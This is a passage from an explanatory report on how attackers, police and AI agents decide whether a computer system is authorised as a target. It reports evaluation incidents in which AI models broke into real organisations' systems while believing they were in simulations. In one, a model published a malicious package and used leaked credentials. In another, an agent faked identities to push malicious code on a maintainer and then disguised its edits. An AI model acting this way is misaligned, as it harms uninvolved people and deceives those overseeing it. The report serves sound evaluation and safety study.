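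The United States has not joined the treaty. Its Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. A revision in July 2023 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### Where the Tallinn experts divided

The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. It expresses only their opinions and is not binding on any government.

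The experts disagreed about whether the presumption in Article 52 binds countries outside the treaty. They settled on weaker wording, which lets an attacker conclude that a civilian object has a military use only after a careful assessment. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, part of an online guide, collects governments' views on this. France rejects the Tallinn wording and keeps the presumption, which the Czech Republic also applies. Germany requires a careful assessment first and applies the presumption if substantive doubts remain.

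If doubt remains after the assessment, France and Germany would leave the computer alone. Under the Tallinn wording, a commander could arguably still decide that it was military, provided the assessment had been careful.

The experts also disagreed about whether data counts as an "object". Most held that an object must be material, visible and tangible, so deleting files falls outside these rules unless it has a physical effect or stops a system from working. Israel, Denmark and Chile take a similar view, while Germany, Finland, Norway and Romania extend the protection to civilian data. Under the majority's view, the presumption would protect a library's server but not necessarily its catalog. A hospital's records are better protected, because France specifically protects medical data and Israel points to a separate duty to respect medical units.

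How armed forces may treat a system of uncertain identity also depends on which operations count as attacks. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* describes an operation that damages computer consoles so badly that they must be replaced, which most of the Tallinn experts would call an attack. Germany says that merely entering a foreign network and copying data is not an attack. On that view, an army could enter such a system to find out who uses it before the rules on attacks applied. CCDCOE is stricter and says that even operations short of an attack may be directed only against military objectives.

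### Shared servers and third countries

A commercial data center might carry traffic for both armies in a war and for thousands of businesses. France would decide case by case whether such a system is a military objective, and would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Costa Rica wants the assessment made at the lowest practical level, down to a particular computer, cable or router. Alder's agent similarly separated the patient portal from the server underneath. Both approaches have the same weakness, because damage to one part can spread to the other. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* therefore suggests studying the connections between military and civilian networks before an attack.

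Even when an army has identified the right account on the right server, the server may be in a country that has no part in the war. The army then needs to know whether it may act there without that country's permission, and governments disagree about that too. In 2019, France said that a state's cyberattack on French systems breaches its sovereignty. The UK's attorney general had argued in 2018 that international law contains no such specific rule for cyber operations, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The Tallinn experts accepted that such a rule exists but couldn't agree on whether it covers operations that only change or delete data.

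In a war between states, the law of neutrality raises further questions. Those listed in *Cyberwarfare and International Law*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, include whether the warring sides may use a neutral country's telecommunications for attacks and what the neutral country must do about it.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, began an operation against the media arm of the Islamic State group. Cyber Command's operators logged in to the group's accounts with passwords they had obtained, deleted videos and locked the propagandists out. WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS* (2019) describes the target list as a sheet of paper three feet by seven feet. Each number on it represented a member of the media arm, such as an editor, and that person's accounts and IP addresses.

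The group managed most of its distribution through ten accounts and servers around the world, which also held other customers' files. General Tim Haugh, the task force's deputy commander, told WNYC that his operators meant to touch only "that little sliver of the adversary space". They spent months on small missions to show that they could delete the group's material from a server that also held something vital, such as hospital records.

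The military's orders to Joint Task Force ARES put no geographic limit on its work, according to *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018), a study of the declassified documents. The orders did require the task force to coordinate with other commands and intelligence agencies, and the trouble began with that requirement.

Nakashima (2017) reported in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, based on interviews with current and former officials, that the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting ISIS material. The heads of the CIA, the FBI and the State Department, along with the director of national intelligence, wanted to tell those countries before the operation, especially allies, because they feared losing cooperation on police work and counterterrorism. One former official asked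 how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States.

The defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Cyber Command replied that they already had the authority to act and expected no harmful side effects. They also argued that a warning could leak, which would alert the Islamic State and might expose Cyber Command's methods to other adversaries.

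The two sides disagreed about what the United States owed to the country where a server was located, but they did not dispute whose accounts these were. The argument was also about more than notifying that country. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, quotes a former official who described part of it as "collect vs destroy", since deleting an account also ends any chance of spying on it.

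At least one agency formally refused to agree. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a heavily redacted internal review, the command couldn't resolve all the objections itself. Its commander took them to the defense secretary, and meetings of deputies and then cabinet members changed the plan. Nakashima's sources said the launch was planned for the end of September, so the operation began more than a month late. The published documents don't show how much of that delay the dispute caused.

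The United States notified about 15 countries but acted in only five or six, so at least nine governments learned of an operation that did not take place on their territory. This partly supports the Pentagon's worry about leaks, but also shows how hard it was to predict where the material would be. Nakashima doesn't report whether the United States had notified every country where Cyber Command acted.

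Cyber Command claimed in its review that the operators acted only on "those target elements approved for action". But the command was assessing its own work and, as in Lin and colleagues' university study, keeping to the approved target list doesn't prove that every entry belonged on it.

About a month into the campaign, US intelligence officers concluded that the Islamic State had restored its content or moved it to new servers, according to Nakashima. Each move could give the operators a new machine, hosting company and country to clear. Cyber Command's review says that every mission needed an assessment of what intelligence the United States would gain or lose, a political and military assessment, a legal review and a plan of operations. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* reported that internal briefings called the vetting of targets "lengthy and difficult".

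One solution proposed in the released documents was to pass some targets to coalition partners, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). This is like asking Alder's service provider to check its own console, except that a coalition partner may have no more right than the United States to act in the country concerned.

In 2018, the Trump administration replaced the approval rules with a classified set that requires less review by other agencies. Officials have said the new process is much quicker. It presumably also gives agencies such as the State Department fewer chances to object when a target turns up in an ally's data center, and it doesn't settle whether the ally's consent is needed.

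### Police searches of hidden computers

Police face a different problem when a suspect hides a computer's location. In the United States, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, used to let magistrate judges authorize searches only in their own districts, with few exceptions. Investigators who didn't know where a computer was therefore didn't know which judge to ask for a warrant.

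In 2015, the FBI took over Playpen, a child abuse website whose visitors used the anonymity software Tor. A magistrate judge in Virginia approved a search of any computer that logged in, to obtain its real IP address. The search reached more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Many courts later found that the judge exceeded her powers under Rule 41, though most let prosecutors use the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

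An amendment took effect on December 1, 2016. A judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can now authorize a remote search inside or outside that district, if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location. A second part of the amendment covers hacked computers in five or more districts, which helps police deal with networks of infected machines.

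If the hidden computer turns out to be in Ohio, a warrant from Virginia remains valid. The officers must make reasonable efforts to give a copy to the person whose property they searched or whose information they took. If the computer turns out to be in Romania, Rule 41 does not require them to stop or to tell the Romanian authorities. When the Justice Department proposed the change in 2013, it told the rules committee that a warrant would have no effect abroad, but that having one would help show the search was reasonable. An officer could therefore comply with the rule and still break Romanian law.

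The Netherlands gave its police a comparable power in March 2019. A prosecutor investigating a serious crime can order officers to break into a computer that the suspect uses, if an investigating judge authorizes it. The order has to identify the computer if possible and say whether the data are known to be outside the country. If investigators know or can reasonably find out that the computer is abroad, they are expected to ask the other country for legal assistance. They may proceed alone if they have tried to locate the computer and failed, but they have to turn to the other country if they later learn that it is there.

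In most of the European Union, a 2014 directive requires a country that intercepts someone's communications, and then discovers that the person is in another member state, to notify that state immediately. The other state has 96 hours to object. It can require the interception to end and restrict the use of what the police have already collected. In 2024, the EU's highest court held that the duty to notify covers police who infiltrate devices to collect messages. The case arose after French police penetrated EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that many criminals used.

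The American rule is therefore mainly about which judge can approve the search, and it applies in much the same way if the computer turns out to be abroad. Under the Dutch and EU rules, another government then becomes involved and may refuse. If Alder's agent learned that a bakery now held asset B's address, its situation would be closer to the Dutch one, because it would know whose permission it lacked.

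Police can also ask a judge to approve an intrusion to identify a computer's owner, an option the agent lacks. The judge in the Playpen case approved a limited intrusion to find out whose the computers were. Investigators could then seek an ordinary warrant for a suspect's home. Alder can't approve even a limited intrusion into a machine that may belong to the bakery.

### Stuxnet's description of its target

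The operations described so far depended on people who could look at a target and change their minds. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, mostly had to operate without such people. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and journalists have widely attributed it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

Stuxnet's makers defined the target by its equipment. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), one of the program's payloads (the parts that do the damage) acted only if it found a particular Siemens industrial controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters also had to come from either of two companies, one Iranian and one Finnish, and be running within a range of high speeds.

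Unlike a list of addresses, this kind of scope can stay accurate when addresses change. The description would still have fitted the plant's computers if the plant had renumbered its network, and a bakery's computers would have failed the check even if the bakery had taken over one of the plant's old addresses. Alder could similarly define part of its scope by the software and settings that its servers share.

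But a program usually has to get into a computer before it can inspect the computer's equipment. Stuxnet spread from machine to machine in search of one that led to the right controller, and by late September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers. About 60% were in Iran, and some 40,000 were elsewhere. The oil company Chevron later said that it had found the program on its network and that it had caused no damage.

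The makers limited the program's spread in two ways. A copy on a USB drive would erase itself after infecting three computers, and the program would stop spreading altogether on June 24, 2012. Neither limit depended on who owned the computer, and the conditions that kept the payload from damaging the wrong plant did not stop the program from infecting computers elsewhere.

Whether malware's spread to unintended systems matters depends on what the law protects. Germany holds that malware may spread widely through civilian systems without violating the principle of distinction (the duty to tell military targets from civilian ones), as long as it damages only a specific military target. That position concerns armed conflict, and it is doubtful that Stuxnet was part of one. In a penetration test, all 40,000 Stuxnet infections outside Iran would have been unauthorized intrusions, even if the program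 did nothing else.

### When nobody can be asked

Natanz's control computers weren't connected to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers couldn't count on reaching it there, although it could contact them from some of the machines it infected. They therefore had to build in everything it needed for the sabotage beforehand, including a test for whether it had found the right plant.

In Operation Glowing Symphony, a room full of operators and analysts waited for an order to begin, and a checklist required them to update Cyber Command every six hours. Martelle notes exceptions for internal disagreements, changes to the mission and calls to cease operations. Someone who had doubts about an account could raise them before anyone deleted it.

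The duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 is difficult to apply without such contact. A commander may learn that a target has become civilian and have no way to stop the program. The program can stop itself only if its makers anticipated the change and gave it a way to detect it. Suppose a plant with the equipment that Stuxnet checked for had switched to making material for hospitals. The controllers and converters might have stayed the same, in which case the payload would still have run. A second plant with identical equipment would also have been at risk, because the check identified the type of installation but not its owner.

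Some military lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to perform it, so a machine could do it if it did it well enough. An AI agent would have an advantage over Stuxnet here, because it could read a delivery schedule on the plant's network and infer that the customers were hospitals. That might be enough for the agent to call off the attack. Such inferences would help less if the agent needed permission for something new. If the same network led to a supplier in a third country, the agent could identify the owner of the supplier's server and still lack approval from a commander, judge or foreign government to go further.

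People who launch an agent they can't contact can prepare for systems of uncertain identity by writing narrower conditions for when it acts and setting an expiry date, as Stuxnet's makers did. They can also forbid it to enter any system they haven't described, but an agent that has to search for its target, as Stuxnet did, might then never find it. Because they can't correct a wrong condition after the launch, they need stronger evidence about the target beforehand than they would if they could call the agent back.

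## What have AI agents done when a target might not have been authorized?

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six runs, Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents because four of them involved the same company.

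All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and find a piece of secret text, called the flag, that the organizers have hidden there. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The exercises also had no written scope, since the prompts put no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

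In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It now said that Claude's reasoning had been biased and its behavior reckless, and that Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

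An agent can attack the wrong system for several reasons. It may mistake the system for one it is allowed to attack. It may know what the system is but have no instructions about whether an action is allowed. Or it may recognize that an action is forbidden and do it anyway. Real cases are hard to sort this way because investigators learn what a model recognized mainly from the reasoning it writes before each action, and that reasoning doesn't always include everything that influenced the model.

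### The company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the right machine for about 1,800 actions without finding the name, then looked for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real company with a nearly identical name, whose web application was open to the internet. In the most aggressive of four runs, Opus 4.7 downloaded the users' email addresses, deleted an account and read chat histories.

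The model had reason to think this was its target because the name matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. But it also found 433 accounts and wrote in its reasoning that they belonged to real users. So it had read the evidence about the site correctly, but it wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

Anthropic later cut off copies of the log at various points and asked the model questions. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, and in 75% it said it had authorization to enter the system. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. Most clients would want a human tester to stop and ask if there seemed to be a one-in-four chance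 that the system belonged to an unrelated company.

Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points after changing the text the model saw. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted against the real site.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Scanned, changed data or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A domain registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% |
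| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already accepted that the company was real. The notice made a large difference because it concerned permission. Few websites display a notice forbidding penetration testing, so an agent that proceeds until it sees one will attack most of the third-party websites it finds.

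Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or authorization without being asked in only 1.5% of the replays. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. That result probably overstates how well the model understood its position during the attack, because the question was leading and Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers.

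An OpenAI model made a similar mistake in another of Irregular's exercises. OpenAI (2026) says the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model used a basic flaw to break into the website there. It then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic names the site, so it isn't clear whether their models attacked the same one. Opus 4.7 did find accounts with names such as `ctf@example.com`, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

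### The package registry

Claude Mythos 5 attacked systems whose owners it did not know. While exploring a fictional company's network, it read a document with instructions for employees to install a certain Python package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches the victim through software the victim trusts.

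The model needed a PyPI account to publish anything, and the account required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one and tried to use other people's payment credentials. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

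The model had considered whether the registry was real. It noticed that PyPI had protection against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". It also recognized that uploading to the real registry would be an unacceptable attack on outsiders. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the genuine organizations that had issued the websites' security certificates. It also took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that the environment was staged.

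In both arguments, the model treated a gap in its knowledge as evidence about the world. A model learns from text collected before its release, so a correct date can seem to be in the future. Mythos 5 interpreted later evidence the same way. When the security companies' scanners installed its package, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the evidence was too weak for the model to recognize. It showed each result from the run, without the surrounding log, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled only 1% of them that way, assigned 72% to the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but during a long task it usually attributed it to the simulation.

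An experiment by Anthropic casts doubt on whether the incident was an ordinary case of mistaken identity. Anthropic replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, much as before. If the false belief that the systems weren't real had driven the behavior, weakening that belief should have changed the behavior.

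Mythos 5 did better when Anthropic added a line saying that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not a replica. It never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. So the model avoided a system it had been told was real, but a strong suspicion that a system was real did not stop it. It behaved like a tester who doubts that a server belongs to the client and avoids checking.

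It is less clear whether the model was deceiving anyone. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when it thought its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. Researchers also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These tools picked up a signal that the environment was real in 19% of the actions for which the model's reasoning described a simulation. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can describe that activity inaccurately. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

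Anthropic found that a simpler factor also influenced the model, its tendency to continue what it was already doing. In another set of replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the harmful step. The original prompt contained no such rule, but this result might worry a client who states the scope once, at the start of a test that lasts many hours.

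### Machines next to the target

An unreleased Anthropic research model began its exercise on the correct machine, but the machine was set to run for only 24 hours and shut down while the model was still working. The model then searched for its target and reached the public internet.

The model spent much longer than Mythos 5 considering whether the internet was real, and ran experiments to find out. Some results suggested a simulation, such as replies that seemed to arrive too quickly, while others suggested the real internet, such as a certificate that exactly matched a genuine one. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. A fresh copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% of it indicated a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

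The model then scanned about 9,000 targets, including addresses near its original machine. It decided that the machines at nearby addresses were targets for other contestants and therefore in scope. This was a poor inference even for a simulation, since permission to attack one machine doesn't extend to another contestant's. On a real cloud platform, neighboring addresses usually belong to unrelated customers. The model tried to break into several of these systems and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a program that let it control the machine remotely.

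More than 200 actions later, the model saw the name of a real company and recognized that the system was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise. It declared the system out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as the behavior it most wanted to see, although it wished the model had stopped sooner.

The September replays made the decision look much less dependable. Anthropic restarted the model from the moment it recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of replays. If every ten actions gave the model another independent 5.5% chance of backing away, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10). But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has found an excuse to continue once may keep using it.

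The model seems to have continued partly because it had no way to give up. Anthropic added an instruction that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay with this instruction, the model abandoned the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

The incident from January supports this explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to end the exercise with a command, but a configuration error kept the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it reached an outside organization's machine, used a password from a file there to become an administrator, and read one person's private information.

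This version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation. It thought the machines were part of the exercise, and considered that they might belong to someone else in only about 1% of its reasoning passages. In one of those passages, it wondered whether a machine was just a random Windows server in the same address range, but it didn't investigate. It never questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission. An agent that found asset B, Alder's machine with the unfamiliar login page, would be doing the same if it noted that the machine might belong to a stranger and then started guessing passwords.

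### What the comparison between models can show

In its July account, Anthropic reported that its oldest model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while its newest stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

The warning was justified because the models faced different exercises, found different evidence and had different opportunities to do damage. The replays also showed that the research model's good decision was unusual even for that model. Anthropic now considers Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7, the most worrying of the three models it examined in depth.

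Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic. It published the Mythos 5 log, so outsiders can check that part of its account. It also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents, with access to the logs and to Anthropic employees for an initial eight weeks. METR (2026) also says that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

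The number of known incidents is weak evidence of how often agents do this in paid penetration tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million logs for its September assessment and found no other cases as serious as the four. But most of those logs did not involve an agent that had orders to attack something, an open internet connection and a task it couldn't finish.

### An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

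The prompts in Anthropic's exercises did not define a scope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote a scope for its tests, but it had a gap. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

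Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), which accounted for both of that model's actions. These percentages are not a reliable measure of either model's tendencies. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity, and it left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI says the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. A sensible human tester might also have been unsure about some uses. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used one of them to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. Penetration testers often use outside services in this way. But the server held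 malicious data aimed at software on the range, and AISI considered the action unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the range.

Missing instructions are a much weaker explanation for what Mythos 5 did. It tried to insert malicious code into a real, volunteer-run open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

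The prompt listed the networks that the agent could attack, and the project wasn't on any of them. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive strangers, and AISI admits that it hadn't thought such an instruction necessary. But an agent doesn't need a specific ban on each target outside the list to understand that those targets are off limits.

The attempt to hide the activity suggests that the agent expected people to object. But the agent may not have thought those people were real, since an agent that believed the attack was simulated might also hide a trick from a simulated defender. AISI calls its evidence on this point mixed. It says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people, according to a passage from its technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

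A mistake in AISI's prompt may also have contributed. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that it couldn't reach the flag without going outside the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. The title of AISI's later study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, indicates that AISI faults both the model and the test.

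Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the AISI and Irregular cases together, as attempts to compromise outside systems that sometimes succeeded, but their consequences were very different. In Irregular's exercises, agents got into real organizations' systems and used the credentials they found there. AISI says its agents' most serious attempts failed and it has found no resulting harm, though it credits this largely to alert people rather than any technical barrier.

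### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic stresses that in its own cases, Claude reached the internet by a path someone had left open, while OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

That difference affects what an agent could reasonably believe about its scope. An open path is poor evidence of permission, but an agent might think that the organizers provided the path. A barrier is evidence that the organizers wanted the agent to stay on one side, so an agent that breaks through it has much less reason to think that the systems beyond it are part of the exercise.

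Caldwell and colleagues, who created ScopeBench, cite OpenAI's disclosure as a case of searching outside systems that might contain a test's solutions. An agent with that aim hasn't mistaken the outside system for its target. The attack therefore looks more like a knowing violation than Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the same name does, although the aim alone doesn't show whether the models recognized that the action was forbidden.

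Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would repeat it. An agent could get the flag only by breaking into an internal system and then into a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic had told the agent that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. The exploits were easy, so the test measured the models' willingness rather than their skill. The result suggests that rewarding cheating in training may make such attacks more likely, but it can't show that this is what happened at OpenAI.

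### Do newer models stay within scope more reliably?

Anthropic also simulated exercises like the ones in its incidents, with a task that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. In 82% of runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

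The improvement is large, but the rates are hard to interpret because another AI model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behavior. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, but the danger is that an agent will draw the same conclusion on the real internet, as Mythos 5 did.

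Replays of the real logs avoid part of this problem because their evidence came from real systems. Anthropic gave other models the research model's log, starting where the research model recognized the real company. Mythos 5.1 backed away in about 14% of replays and Mythos 5 in under 1%. Apart from the research model, no other model backed away in any. A model that takes over another's half-finished attack may behave differently from one that has made all the decisions itself. Even so, the name of a real company rarely made any of these models stop.

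However, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

OpenAI, however, says that across its own alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's claim covers many kinds of restriction, and a model can break fewer rules in total while breaking one rule more often.

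Skill may also explain part of the increase that AISI found. A more skilled model can carry a supply-chain attack further, so it may show more attack activity than a weaker model that is equally willing. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability. A more skilled intruder is still worse for the owner of an out-of-scope system, even if it is no more willing to intrude.

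The revised version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published six days after the original, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The Claude incidents illustrate this, because Anthropic tests its models before release but had never given them a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution in scope.

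### When the boundary is clear

In every incident so far, investigators have had to ask whether the model understood where the boundary was. In ScopeBench, Caldwell and colleagues removed most of that uncertainty by stating the boundary plainly. The flag in every task can be reached only through a forbidden action, so an agent given the rules that submits the correct flag must have broken them.

The researchers gave each of the 30 tasks three sets of instructions. One imposed no restrictions, to measure the agent's ability. The other two stated the same scope, one in casual language and the other in formal language. Eight models attempted each version three times, for a total of 2,160 runs, 1,440 of which had a stated scope.

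Flags proved 227 violations, but an agent can also enter a forbidden system without finding the flag. The researchers therefore had another AI model read the log of every scoped run that produced no flag. It found 331 more violations, bringing the total to 558, or 39% of the scoped runs. In 46 of the additional cases, the agent had obtained the flag but not submitted it. The researchers often saw agents recognize at this stage that they had gone out of scope and start looking for a permitted solution, but the unauthorized intrusion had already happened.

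Each model's score combines both kinds of evidence. If *m* is the share of scoped runs with a proven violation and *q* is the share of the remaining runs that the AI judge flagged, the violation rate is *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *m* was 32.2% and *q* was 49.2%, so its violation rate was 0.322 + 0.678 × 0.492, or about 65.6%. Its adherence was therefore 34.4%, the lowest of the eight models.

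The judge was somewhat too strict. An expert checked 50 runs that it had flagged and agreed with 36 of the flags, and found no violations in 50 runs that it had cleared. Correcting for this raises Sonnet 4.6's adherence to 38.1%. The highest score, 86.7% for Trinity Large Thinking, rises to 95.6%.

A model can score high simply because it isn't skilled enough to go out of scope. Trinity, for example, completed only 12.2% of its attempts without restrictions. But greater hacking skill doesn't have to mean less restraint. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of its unrestricted attempts, compared with 71.1% for Sonnet 4.6, and stayed within scope more than twice as often, in 70.0% of runs.

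Formal wording did not help on average, as the violation rates for casual and formal instructions differed by only 0.4 percentage points across all the models. Opus 4.8 violated the casual version more often, by 11.1 points, but 30 tasks are too few to say much about a single model. Putting a scope into a formal document without making it clearer probably won't make an agent follow it more closely.

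The dead ends put agents under as much pressure as possible, because an agent that obeys has to accept failure. An agent in an ordinary penetration test can usually try another server, but the agents in the real incidents were often just as stuck as agents at those dead ends. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions without finding its flag, the research model's target had shut down, and the early version of Opus 4.6 couldn't end its exercise.

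ScopeBench's clear rules also make it easier to rule out a misidentified target or missing instructions as the cause of a violation. An agent that reassigns a helpdesk ticket after the client has told it not to change ticket ownership may have broken the rule knowingly, or it may have lost sight of the rule many steps earlier, as Mythos 5 seemed to do in the replays with the scope reminder. A count of violations doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

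ScopeBench also doesn't measure judgment about unclear ownership, because its tasks involve only web applications and include none of the reassigned addresses or partner networks that Alder's agent would encounter. A model could score 100% on ScopeBench and still attack asset B, because asset B's address is on the list and no rule mentions the machine.

Even with clear rules, people did not always agree on what counted as a violation. Five human experts reviewed 100 ScopeBench runs and marked each action they thought was out of scope. For 68 runs, all five agreed on whether a violation had occurred, and in 57 of those they agreed that one had. They disagreed on the other 32, possibly in some cases because an expert missed an action in a long log. The experts also had a written scope and a complete record of what the agent did, whereas an agent that finds asset B has to decide with less information.

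## What evidence can show whose system it is?

An agent that doubts whether asset B is still Alder's can look for evidence without attacking the asset. Public records, the machine's responses to ordinary visitors and Alder's own files may all help. These sources bear on three different questions: which system the identifier now refers to (identity), who controls it (control) and who may authorize an intrusion (permission).

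| Evidence | What it attests | Who can write it | How it goes stale | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address-registry record | Which organization received a block of addresses | The registry, the holder and sometimes the holder's provider | Nobody updates it after a lease, merger or closure | Control |
| Routing announcement | Which network delivers traffic for a block | Any network operator, though others may reject it | The agent relies on an old copy | Identity |
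| DNS record | Which address a name leads to, or the reverse | The domain's owner, or the manager of the address | The owner moves the service and forgets the record | Identity |
| Certificate | That someone controlled a domain name on the day of issue | A public issuer, or anyone if it is self-signed | The domain changes hands before the certificate expires | Identity and control |
| Name or logo on a page | What the page's operator chose to display | The page's operator | The company changes its name or sells the site | Control |
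| Cloud account or tenant identifier | Which customer's account contains a resource | The cloud provider | The customer releases the resource | Control |
| Client's asset inventory | What the client had at the last update | The client's staff or software | The client adds or retires systems | Identity and control |
| Client's own answer | What the contact believes and is willing to permit | The authorizing contact | The system changes after the answer | All three |

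### Address registries

Five regional registries distribute blocks of IP addresses and publish who received them. Anyone can look up a record through WHOIS or its more structured successor, RDAP. APNIC's *IP address to organization name map* (2026) explains how to find the name of a block's holder at the Asia-Pacific registry. A public file gives a code for each holder, and a second lookup turns the code into a name. For example, an entry dated 1994 leads to APNIC Research and Development.

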